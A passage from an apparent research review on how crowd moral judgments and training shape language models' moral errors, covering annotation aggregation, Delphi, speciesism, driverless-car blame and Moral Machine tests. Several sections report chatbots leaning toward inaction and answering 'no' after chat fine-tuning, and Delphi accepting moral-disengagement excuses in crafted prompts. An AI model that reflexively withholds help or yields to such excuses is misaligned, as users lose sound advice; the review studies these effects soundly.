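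Later training can erase even a well-estimated distribution of judgments. Suppose 60% of contractors prefer an honest apology to a charming lie about a flat tyre. The reward model should score the apology 0.41 points higher. If reinforcement learning then reaches the optimum, it multiplies the assistant's starting odds of writing the apology rather than the lie by exp(0.41/*β*), where *β* is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting odds are even and *β* is 0.1, the assistant will write the apology about 98% of the time.

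For the flat tyre, that may be what the developer wants, since a user needs one usable message. It is worse for a contested question, where a 60–40 split among contractors would become an almost uniform answer for millions of users. A distribution also doesn't show what the assistant should do, such as whether a prejudice held by a third of people should influence its advice at all.

### Moral language that annotators missed

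A recent test of moral labelling shows that much depends on how researchers combine annotators' answers, and it may also show errors that many annotators share. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared how well language models and people spot moral themes in more than 100,000 short texts. The five themes, taken from a theory by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Annotators marked whether a text expressed each theme, not whether anyone had acted wrongly.

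Only one of the three collections was crowd-sourced, with 654 people marking passages from news articles. Twenty-three trained annotators marked the tweets, and six trained coders marked the Reddit comments. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2024 or 2025, then did the same task.

Skorski and Landowska used a statistical model instead of a majority vote. The model estimates how often each annotator misses a theme and how often she reports one that isn't there, then uses these rates to calculate the probability that the theme is present. Suppose that 20% of comments express loyalty, and that each annotator notices it half the time and wrongly reports it in 5% of the other comments. If one of three annotators reports loyalty, the majority vote is that it is absent. The model gives a 41% probability that it is present, because misses are common and false reports are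 rare.

By this method, people missed a theme 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 19.4% for the language models. People were less likely than the models to report a theme that wasn't there (10.1% of cases against 16.1%). Even trained annotators, who marked tweets and Reddit comments, missed themes between 41% and 59% of the time, depending on the theme.

If these figures are right, majority voting makes misses more common. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority is more reliable than one person only if each person is right more than half the time, and these annotators notice a theme only 47.3% of the time. A majority vote of three such annotators would miss 54% of the themes, and a vote of 101 would miss about 71%, even if their misses were independent.

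The same two researchers had come to nearly the opposite conclusion about language models a month earlier. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, counted a theme as present if any annotator had reported it, which is common practice in this field. By that rule, the models missed a great deal. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 on the Reddit comments show how large the difference is:

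| Theme | Missed, if any annotator's report counts | Missed, by the statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% |

A different prompt may explain a little of this. In the earlier study, a more elaborate prompt lowered Claude's miss rates on these comments by 6 to 12 percentage points, far less than most of the gaps in the table. The main reason is probably that the earlier rule applies a label whenever even one annotator reports it. If three annotators each independently report loyalty by mistake in 5% of the comments without it, about 14% of those comments end up with the label, and a language model that correctly leaves it off is counted as missing it.

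The statistical model is more sensible than that rule, but it may overstate the language models' accuracy. Skorski and Landowska added each language model to the calculation as one more annotator, so its answers helped determine which answers counted as correct when they scored it. In the loyalty example, suppose a language model reports loyalty in 90% of the comments where it is present and 15% of those where it is absent. If it reports loyalty in this comment, the probability that loyalty is present rises from 41% to 81%. This influence is likely to be strongest in the crowd-sourced news passages, which had an average of only 1.3 human annotations each.

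The models' advantage also shrinks when the task is only to decide whether a Reddit comment contains any moral theme. People averaged 75% and the three language models scored between 62% and 74% on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting moral themes and to recognizing comments that have none.

None of these figures directly shows that annotators tend to miss the same things. The calculation assumes that when a theme is present, annotators miss it independently of one another. If they all overlook the same subtle comments, the statistical model will treat the missing labels as good evidence that the theme is absent. Detecting an error the whole group shares requires a judgment from outside it.

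Skorski and Landowska did have an independent expert check posts where the language models had found much more moral content than the annotators had. The expert sided with the models in most cases. But the paper describes the sample only as "a selection of posts" and leaves the details to its supplementary material, so the check can't support the overall miss rate of 52.7%. It also covered only disagreements where the annotators might have missed something, so it couldn't show how often they were right to find less.

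In one published example, a commenter calls a therapist's breach of confidence "immoral and extremely disrespectful". No annotator reported a moral theme, while Claude reported all five. Several people are unlikely to have overlooked the word "immoral". The Reddit collection has a separate label, "thin morality", which the earlier study counted as no theme. If the later study did the same, the annotators may have noticed the moral language but not assigned it to any of Haidt's five themes. Claude's claim that the comment expresses sanctity, because it treats confidentiality as sacred, is debatable too.

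*Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*, an article that Landowska's employer, Kozminski University, published about the study, argues that missing a moral problem is more dangerous than seeing one that isn't there. That is plausible for threats of violence, but less so for a chatbot that lectures people about harmless messages. According to the article, the two researchers are also developing a platform for auditing the moral sensitivity of AI systems, which gives them an interest in the result. A more convincing check would give several outside experts a random sample of posts, including some where the annotators had seen more than the models, without telling the experts which reports came from the annotators and which from the models.

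## Whether models reproduce the errors in human judgments

When most annotators share an error, averaging leaves it in the labels, and training then rewards a model for repeating it. Models very likely pick up some human moral errors this way. But most of the evidence shows only that people and models make similar mistakes, which can happen even if the models didn't learn them from the labels.

### What would show that a model inherited an error

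Suppose workers call the broken airport promise wrong 80% of the time when the narrator is a brother and 60% of the time when she is a sister, although they say that sex shouldn't matter. A model trained on their labels shows the same 20-point gap. The labels may have caused it, but it could also come from the ordinary text the model was trained on first. To find out, a developer can go back to the same starting model, train it on labels without the gap, and test both versions on new cases. The more the gap shrinks, the more of it the labels caused, so a drop from 20 points to 3 would mean they caused most of it.

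To show that a model inherited an error from crowd judgments, researchers have to find the error in the labels, find it in the trained model, and show that the model's error weakens when they change only the labels. They should also train each version several times, because two runs on identical labels can differ by chance.

A resemblance between people and models is much weaker evidence. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, tested 1,100 people for status quo bias, a preference for the option presented as the current arrangement. They gave models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 the participants' demographic details and chat transcripts, and asked the models to emulate the participants. The models reproduced the bias, although nobody had trained them on the participants' choices. A model can therefore show a human bias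 simply because someone asked it to imitate a human.

### Excuses that worked on Delphi

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *moral disengagement* for eight ways people excuse conduct they would otherwise condemn. Someone who has lied might say that the lie served a good cause (moral justification), that the boss ordered it (displacement of responsibility), that everyone took part (diffusion of responsibility) or that the victim deserved it (attribution of blame). People also give the act a harmless name, compare it with something worse, play down the damage, or talk about the victim as less than human.

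AI ethics researchers Thilo Hagendorff and David Danks tested these excuses on Delphi, the model trained on crowd judgments. For each excuse, they used four questionnaire items and 15 variations written by assistants who didn't know the hypothesis, for a total of 152 prompts. Delphi accepted almost every prompt that used moral justification or displaced responsibility. It mostly resisted euphemisms and attempts to shift the blame, and did fairly well against diffusion of responsibility, comparisons and dehumanising language.

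Hagendorff and Danks conjecture that Delphi learned this pattern from its training data, but they tested only the model's behaviour. They didn't look for labels in which people accepted these excuses, or retrain Delphi on different labels. They give no figures for how people answer the same prompts. If people fall for euphemisms as easily as for appeals to a good cause, Delphi's pattern would be evidence against the idea that it copied people.

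The sample is small, as Hagendorff and Danks acknowledge. It has only 19 prompts per excuse, and many are variations on one another. If Delphi had accepted an excuse in 18 of 19 independent prompts, its true acceptance rate could still plausibly be as low as 74%. That uncertainty is too small to explain the contrast between the excuses it accepted and those it resisted.

A bigger problem is that Hagendorff and Danks themselves decided that all the prompts described immoral behaviour. This is hardest to decide for prompts involving moral justification, because a good purpose sometimes does justify an act that is normally wrong. Delphi was arguably right to excuse killing a bear to save a child. A model trained on many such sound verdicts may overgeneralise from them, as Delphi did when it approved of genocide that creates jobs. The error would then come from training on crowd judgments, even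 if all of them were correct. Correcting labels wouldn't fix it, but adding cases in which a good purpose doesn't justify the act might.

### A model that learned only from choices

Training a model that has never read ordinary text is one way to rule out such text as the source of a bias. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small network, with two layers and about 104,000 parameters, on millions of choices from the Moral Machine. For each of 23 kinds of character, the network receives a code for the kind, the number present and the side they are on, rather than sentences. It predicted 77% of visitors' choices in scenarios held back from training, although Goel and colleagues don't compare this with a simple rule such as always saving more lives.

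They then generated 20,000 artificial scenarios to estimate how much each character's presence on one side changed the probability that the network would favour that side, adjusting for group size. A pregnant woman raised the probability by 12 percentage points, a stroller by 11 and a girl by 9. A criminal lowered it by 10 points, an old woman by 6, a cat by 5 and a homeless person by 4.

Before training, the code for "criminal" means nothing to the network, so the network can only have learned from visitors' choices to value criminals less. This is good evidence that a model can learn a bias from collected judgments without training on ordinary text. Goel and colleagues didn't retrain the network on altered choices, but that matters less here because the network had no other information about criminals.

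The estimates don't match visitors' preferences very well, though. Visitors favoured humans over pets more strongly than almost anything else, yet by this measure an old woman counted against her side slightly more than a cat did. The bias against criminals also may not be an error. Some visitors may think on reflection that a criminal has a weaker claim to be saved, but few would say that about a homeless person.

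Goel and colleagues also looked for where in the network the biases arise. They correlated the network's attention weights, which control how much one part of the input influences another, with its preference for the favoured group. The bias against criminals appeared almost entirely in the first layer, and the preference for humans over animals mostly in the second. They suggest that a developer could remove a particular bias by adjusting the component responsible instead of rebalancing the whole dataset.

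They didn't test this, and a correlation doesn't show that changing the attention weights would remove the bias. Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that it would. They switched off 45 neurons that seemed to carry the network's overall moral score, and the network's agreement with that score fell only from 92.1% to 90.8%, so the rest of the network could evidently produce most of that agreement without them.

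### Blaming the driverless car

People tend to blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same accident. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do the same, using answers they collected in 2023. Their first two studies reused accidents from earlier experiments, which might have been in the models' training data, so they wrote a new one for the third. In it, a car suddenly changes lanes, and a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid it, goes out of control and kills a pedestrian. The 259 Chinese participants and the two models rated blame from 1 to 10.

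| Who judged | Blame if a human was driving | Blame if the vehicle drove itself | Gap in points | Gap in standard deviations (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

GPT-4's gap in points is about twice as large as people's, while GPT-3.5's is smaller. In the last column, both models look far more biased than people, largely because repeated answers from one model vary much less than answers from different people.

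Chu and colleagues suggest that the same bias may have different causes in people and in models. Earlier researchers had proposed that people blame machines more because accidents caused by machines are more upsetting, or because the machine's action seems more intentional. GPT-4 presumably has no feelings, and in the second study it rated driverless cars' actions as less intentional than human drivers', whereas American participants in the original experiment had rated them as more intentional. The cause in people isn't settled either, since participants in the third study felt no worse about the crash when the vehicle drove itself.

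These results show only that the models' bias resembles people's, because Chu and colleagues couldn't see or change the models' training labels. They take the bias in the new accident as a sign that the models may not simply be repeating a bias from their training data. A model couldn't have memorised an answer about the new accident, but it could have picked up a general suspicion of driverless cars from news stories and online comments and applied it there. The models also got almost the same instructions as people, which may have led them to answer like survey participants.

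Chu and colleagues point out that the bias may not be an error. People may reasonably be sceptical of a new technology, or hold it to a higher standard to push its makers to improve it. The comparison was also uneven, because one version asked about the driver and the other about the automated system and its manufacturer. A company that sells a vehicle that can't swerve safely may deserve more blame than a driver who did his best.

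### When nobody marks the error

Most people see nothing wrong with eating chicken. Critics call such attitudes *speciesism*, which means giving a being's interests less weight just because of its species. Takeshita and Rzepka (2024), in *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research*, searched the commonsense part of ETHICS for the names of animals and meats and found 864 examples, 163 of which they considered speciesist. One was "I ate broccoli, chicken liver, fava beans, with a nice chianti", which workers had labelled not wrong. (The line echoes the cannibal in *The Silence of the Lambs*, so the worker presumably swapped in chicken to make the meal innocent.)

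They then asked three models whether the actions in these 163 examples were wrong. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they also tried a prompt that told the model to consider veganism and opposition to speciesism.

| Model | Wrong | Not wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 6 | 157 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9 | 115 | 39 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 100 | 62 |
| GPT-3.5, with the vegan prompt | 20 | 134 | 9 |
| GPT-4, with the vegan prompt | 101 | 38 | 24 |

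If these labels are mistaken, Delphi meets two parts of the standard for inheritance, because the error appears in both its training data and its answers. Some of the answers may be recalled labels, since ETHICS was part of that training data. But Takeshita and Rzepka changed the prompt rather than the labels, so GPT-4's shift from 1 to 101 "wrong" answers shows that it could apply a different principle on request, but not where its usual answer came from.

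Researchers can't tell from the labels alone whether the labels are mistaken. If all five workers click "not wrong" for a chicken dinner, they agree fully and a model that copies them scores well on the test, even if the dinner was seriously wrong because of how the chicken lived.

Few researchers seem to have looked for this error. Takeshita and Rzepka searched an archive of research on language technology and got five results for "speciesism", compared with 1,690 for "sexism" and 2,380 for "racism". They suggest recruiting annotators who oppose speciesism. The data would then reflect the disagreement, but that wouldn't settle who is right, and they acknowledge that some philosophers defend speciesism.

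Comparing labels with people's stated principles can help a little. In one earlier experiment, Delphi called killing a cat wrong and killing a cow okay. A worker who gave both answers and believed that only an animal's capacity to suffer matters would have to explain the difference or change one answer. But someone who thinks we owe more to pets because we have taken them into our homes can consistently keep both. A critic would need an ethical argument to show that she is wrong, and more labels wouldn't supply one.

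Newer models don't simply copy people's attitudes to animals. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues gave 17 models 1,003 speciesist statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% as speciesist but called only 34% morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur more often (49%) than for meat (28%), which fits Western custom. The researchers didn't ask people to judge the same statements, so we can't tell whether people would have condemned more or fewer.

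Comparisons of seven models with people on other questions gave mixed results. On a questionnaire about speciesism, the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3 out of 7, while people averaged about 3.6. In a scenario with two sinking boats, however, the models nearly always saved one human over even 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults or children showed. When a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities needed the same medicine, people favoured the human and the models showed no preference.

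Saving the human first isn't necessarily speciesist, since humans usually live longer and other people may depend on them. The models may also have been trained on the questionnaires and learned which answers sound enlightened. Still, simply copying the crowd would not easily explain this mixture. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that both human text and training on human preferences contributed, but say they can't identify the source.

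### Ordinary text or collected judgments?

Ordinary text, rather than moral labels, could explain many of these results. People write cheerfully about roast chicken and anxiously about driverless cars, and a language model is trained on such text before it is trained on any moral labels. The tests of Delphi with less training data suggested that a base model can learn many everyday norms this way, and it could learn common errors too.

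*Delphi's* last stage of training mattered too, but it is hard to say how much. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) notes that an early version of the demo answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", while version 1.04 answered "It's acceptable". This reversal would be evidence that the labels influenced the answers only if nothing but the labels had changed between the versions.

*Instructed to Bias* (2023) left open whether the biases of chat models come from their initial training text, later training or both. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) addressed this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping the later training data. They trained each of two language models three times on each of two collections of instructions with example responses. They then scored the resulting 12 models on 32 cognitive biases, such as framing effects and status quo bias.

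Models with the same starting model had more similar biases than models that shared only their instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how cleanly groups separate, grouping by starting model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. The starting model had the stronger influence, but it didn't fully determine the biases, since even a score of 0.104 means the groups overlapped heavily. Bias scores also varied slightly more between repeated runs than factual knowledge scores did, so retraining a single model isn't enough to test whether an error came from the labels.

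Of these experiments, this one is closest to the test in which only the labels change. But most of the biases were not moral, and the instruction data weren't crowd verdicts on right and wrong. The two main starting models also differed in size and design, so some of the effect may come from those differences rather than from their pretraining text.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested reward models, which learn from ratings of answers. They had the models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". The Gemma and Llama language models showed the same difference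 before they were made into reward models.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical human preferences, changing only the starting model. The starting model still affected the resulting values. The gap between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed during training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons, and it took roughly 100,000 or more to largely remove it. With Qwen, a third family of models, the gap remained after 100,000. Two reward models that other researchers had trained by a different method still differed after more than 630,000.

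Preferring freedom over love is not an error, and a one-word answer is weak evidence of how a model would advise someone. The experiment does show that people's ratings don't simply overwrite what a model has already learned. The ratings did have an effect, though, since the gap narrowed as the models were given more of them.

Text therefore seems to be a major source of models' broad tendencies, while the small Moral Machine network shows that human choices alone can create a bias. A developer can't tell from either result how much of a particular moral error in a language model would disappear if she corrected the labels. For species bias, she could find out by relabelling the 163 ETHICS examples, adding many more of the same kind, and training two copies of the same starting model, one on the old labels and one on the new. If both copies still approved of unfamiliar cases, such as a new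 way of farming octopuses, correcting the labels would not be enough to change the model's answers.

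## How the errors of trained models differ from human errors

Even if labels contained no human errors, a model trained on them might still give bad moral advice, because training can create errors that people rarely make. Finding those errors requires comparing the *error profiles* of people and models: the kinds of mistakes they make, the direction and size of those mistakes, and the cases affected. A model and a crowd that each get a tenth of cases wrong could be wrong about entirely different cases.

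In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared chatbots with people in four studies. They found that chatbots showed one human bias more strongly than people did, and another bias that people barely showed.

### Three comparisons with people

In Study 1, a representative sample of 285 Americans and several models answered 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, which all date from 2023 or 2024. They were asked either to answer as a person would or to advise someone. Nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 set the costs and benefits of an act against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

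In the 13 rule dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and their omission bias was stronger than people's. Dolan reports that they favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a rule, so they weren't simply obeying rules. Gawronski's model separates a preference for inaction from rule-following by including dilemmas in which a rule demands action. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes a set of realistic dilemmas built this way. One is whether to quit a job at a laboratory that tests on animals, where a rule against making animals suffer could support quitting.

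In the nine dilemmas about the common good, the models were more altruistic than people, but this may also partly reflect a preference for inaction. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the helpful option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. If those figures are right, nearly all of the models' extra altruism came from questions where helping required no action.

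For Study 2, the researchers reworded the dilemmas and recruited 474 new participants. The models again preferred inaction. Most were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question was reversed. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, lists GPT-4o as the exception. Study 3, with 491 participants, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, such as whether to help a roommate. The researchers had registered their plans for Studies 2 and 3 in advance, which makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

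Study 3 matters most for a developer who hopes to rely on familiar cases. Greene and Railton both expect people's intuitions to be fairly good in such cases, but a model trained partly on people's answers can still make errors that people don't.

### How to tell inaction from "no"

Suppose the brother who promised an airport lift wakes up tired and asks a chatbot, "Should I get up and drive her?" If it answers "no", it may be biased toward doing nothing or just toward the word "no". To tell which, a researcher also has to ask, "Should I stay in bed?", where "yes" means doing nothing.

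Here are invented results for a model that answers many dilemmas, each worded both ways:

| What the model recommends | By answering "yes" | By answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 10% | 60% |
| Refrain | 40% | 90% |

The model answers "no" to 90% of questions worded "Should I act?" and 60% of those worded "Should I refrain?" Across both wordings, it recommends refraining 65% of the time, 15 points above an even split, and answers "no" 75% of the time, 25 points above. A researcher who used only the first wording would have found that the model recommends refraining 90% of the time and greatly overestimated its omission bias, while one who used only the second would have concluded that it prefers to act.

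People who want advice probably ask "Should I do this?" more often than "Should I refrain from doing this?" For the first question, the biases toward inaction and toward answering "no" add together. The 90% in the table is an even 50% plus 15 points for inaction and 25 for "no".

The table still doesn't prove an omission bias, because refraining may have been the better choice in most of the dilemmas. It helps to compare the model with people judging the same dilemmas. If they recommend refraining 55% of the time, the dilemmas probably don't explain all of the model's 65%, though the model could also be right where people are wrong.

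For the Reddit dilemmas, the news site 404 Media reports an average yes–no gap of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. By those figures, even the least biased model had about twice the human gap. The paper's abstract says only that most models were biased towards "no" and that people weren't.

The exact wording matters as well. 404 Media describes some of the questions as "Am I in the wrong for doing this?" and "Am I in the wrong if I don't?" Someone who thinks either choice is acceptable can consistently answer "no" to both, but not to "Do I leave the meeting to help?" and "Do I stay in the meeting?", another pair in the article. People showed a much smaller gap on the same dilemmas, so this ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

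### What chat training seems to add

In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024. The base model had only been trained to predict text. The second version was a chatbot that Meta had fine-tuned. The third was Centaur, which other researchers had made by training Llama 3.1 on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases likely come from fine-tuning models for chat.

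Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan it was paradoxical that attempts to make a chatbot behave well had caused these biases. He thinks people's ratings of replies are not enough to detect or prevent them. The paper, as 404 Media quotes it, adds that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

Answer ratings could let a bias toward answering no through. For example, one contractor might see a user ask whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and prefer a polite reply that says no. Another contractor might see a different user ask whether to stay in the meeting, and also prefer a polite reply that says no. Each choice looks reasonable by itself. The contradiction is visible only when someone compares the two replies, which the rating task doesn't require.

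Study 4 is therefore mildly encouraging for people who want to train models on case judgments. Centaur learned from people's choices and didn't develop a strong bias toward answering "no". But the comparison can't show that training on answer ratings causes such a bias. Post-training can also include example replies for the model to imitate and training to refuse harmful requests, and either could make a model overcautious. Centaur is also an imperfect stand-in for a model trained on moral verdicts, because its data came from many kinds of psychology experiments and it learned to predict participants rather than advise them.

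The absence of a bias doesn't prove good judgment either. A model that answered by flipping a coin would have 50% in all four cells of the table above, and so would show neither an omission bias nor a yes–no bias. A base model hasn't been trained to answer questions helpfully, so a researcher would want to check whether its answers made sense before preferring it as an adviser.

All three versions also belong to one model family. Another company may use different example replies, give its contractors different instructions or start from a model with different tendencies. In the previous section's experiment on cognitive biases, the starting model mattered more than the choice between two sets of instructions. This result doesn't contradict Study 4, because every model in that experiment had some instruction training, but it is a reason not to generalise from Llama.

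A better test would make three copies of each of several base models. One copy would learn from example replies alone, another from the same replies plus answer ratings, and the third from the same replies plus people's verdicts on the same cases. If only the copies trained on ratings began to favour "no", and this happened with every base model, the ratings would be the likely cause.

### Retests with newer models

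The models in the four studies are now old. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, some much newer, on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and it lies on the road in pain. With you is a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, he is waiting for your decision, and the question is whether you will tell him to kill the deer. In the other, he is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop him.

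Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering answers "yes" and then "no". Someone who opposes killing it answers "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" both times leaves events to take their course, whatever that means for the deer, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. They count "yes" both times as action bias. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Year | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Consistent |
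|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2025 | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 2025 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2026 | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 2026 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |

A model that answered at random would say "no" twice in 25% of pairs and "yes" twice in another 25%, so the first column of percentages is hard to interpret without the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5 contradicted themselves in fewer than a fifth of the pairs, but almost always in favour of inaction. Grok 4.3 contradicted itself in about a quarter of the pairs, with no clear lean. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards action. So a preference for inaction or for "no" persisted in some models from 2025 and 2026, but not all chatbots have it.

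The test can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for answering "no", because inaction is the "no" answer in both versions. GPT-4o, which the earlier version of Cheung and colleagues' paper had described as an exception to the "no" bias, shows no bias towards inaction here. That would make sense if the test partly measures the yes–no bias, though one model is weak evidence. Lee and colleagues could check by adding a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where inaction is the "yes" answer.

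The percentages also describe unusually hard cases. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer each pair from five philosophical viewpoints, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and kept the pairs on which the viewpoints that gave consistent answers disagreed with each other. The eight models in their main test answered "no" to both questions in an average of 30% of these pairs, compared with 12% of a sample of the rejected pairs. The test shows that the models are inconsistent, but not that people would do better, because no people answered the questions. None of the 13 models was among the leading ones by October 2026.

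In the three families where they could compare sizes, the larger model had the lower rate of double "no". For Llama 3.1, it was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. The way the model reasoned before answering also made a big difference:

| What Lee and colleagues asked for (average of eight models) | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just an answer | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
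| Step-by-step reasoning first | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| A moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| A tentative answer, then the case against it | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| A tentative answer, then the reversed situation | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

With step-by-step reasoning, the average lean towards inaction disappeared. But only part of this improvement came from greater consistency, because many double "no" answers became double "yes" answers, and more than a quarter of pairs were still contradictory. Asking a model to challenge its own first answer made things worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that has to answer early tends to choose inaction and then defend it. Telling models to think again does not reliably help, as was also the case with philosophers.

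*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared 14 models on 27 dilemmas, with and without built-in reasoning. Reasoning made the answers more decisive and the justifications more coherent, but it could also move the verdicts further from people's, which is an improvement only if people's verdicts were wrong. The prompt and the request for an explanation often influenced the answers more than the model's design did.

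*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gives some evidence against the idea that models simply favor inaction. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet were given the same dilemmas and rating scales as people, and both models often rated inaction as immoral. But a model can rate a failure to act as wrong and still advise a user not to get involved, so developers who want to know what advice a model gives need to ask it for advice as well as ratings.

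### Stronger preferences than the crowd's

Models can also favor the same choices as people, but much more strongly. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to four models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2) and suggested that models may be less compromising than people. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models, the newest from late 2024.

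GPT-4's answers exaggerated some human preferences. Being human rather than a pet raised a group's chance of being spared by about 60 percentage points among visitors to the Moral Machine and by more than 90 in GPT-4's answers. The preference for women over men was about 10 points for people and 40 for GPT-4, and the preference for pedestrians over passengers was about 10 and 50. Other models reversed people's preferences. Three Claude models from 2024 favoured less fit characters over fitter ones by about 50 points, while people favoured the fitter ones by 20. Updates could also change a model's preferences. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people who crossed legally, but later versions showed little preference for them.

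These figures compare one model with the average of many people, which may make the model look more extreme than it is. Suppose 80% of visitors always save the humans and 20% always save the pets. Each visitor has a preference of 100 points in one direction, but the crowd's average preference is only 80 minus 20, or 60 points. A model with a preference of 90 points would look more extreme than the crowd, though it would be less rigid than any visitor. But the model would not reproduce the visitors' disagreement, so a car company that installed it would apply the same strong preference in every car.

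Majority labels and reinforcement learning can both turn a divided crowd's judgments into firm answers, but bin Ahmad and Takemoto didn't test whether that happened here. The way they asked the questions may have contributed too.

### Differences that come from the test

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's experiment with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and got almost identical results. They then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model either failed to choose or almost always picked (B), and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed. When they kept the original labels but swapped the scenarios they referred to, the model strongly favoured "Case 1", whatever the scenario contained.

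Oh and Demberg also noticed that the original dilemmas didn't distribute features evenly between the labels. Suppose choosing (B) spares the elderly characters in 60% of dilemmas and the young ones in 40%. A model that always picks (B) will appear to favour the elderly by 20 percentage points. With a balanced set of dilemmas, some models had no clear preference on several features, and small changes to the prompt affected some preferences in every model they tested. They conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgments of language models can't be upheld.

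This criticism is fair for a small model from 2023 and for weak preferences in general, but it is less convincing for the strongest preferences. A habit of picking one label can't produce a 90-point preference for humans over pets unless the humans are almost always under that label, so GPT-4 must have been responding to the content. But bin Ahmad and Takemoto, whose paper appeared a month after the criticism, used the same prompts and method as the earlier study. The smaller differences they found between models are therefore somewhat suspect until somebody repeats the test with balanced dilemmas and several sets of labels.

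The same criticism doesn't undermine the yes–no bias, because that bias is itself a dependence on wording. Dolan reports that both biases that Cheung and colleagues found appeared with different ways of prompting. The label effects are still part of the error profile, though. People's moral answers also shift with framing and order, but Oh and Demberg cite research in which models, unlike people, changed their survey answers because of typos and rearranged letters. A developer who tests a model only for the framing effects psychologists have found in people would miss this sensitivity.

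Oh and Demberg found that the models were much more accurate on cases that weren't dilemmas, and that their answers to those cases changed less when the wording changed. The models seem least reliable when several considerations conflict, which is also when a user is most likely to want advice.

### The same verdict with different motives

A model can match people's moral verdicts but attribute different motives to the person being judged. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a doctor, Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. Bauer either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a national newspaper. In an earlier study, two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated Bauer's character and possible motives on a six-point scale.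 Wu and Dreher collected the same ratings from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024, and from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, both from 2025.

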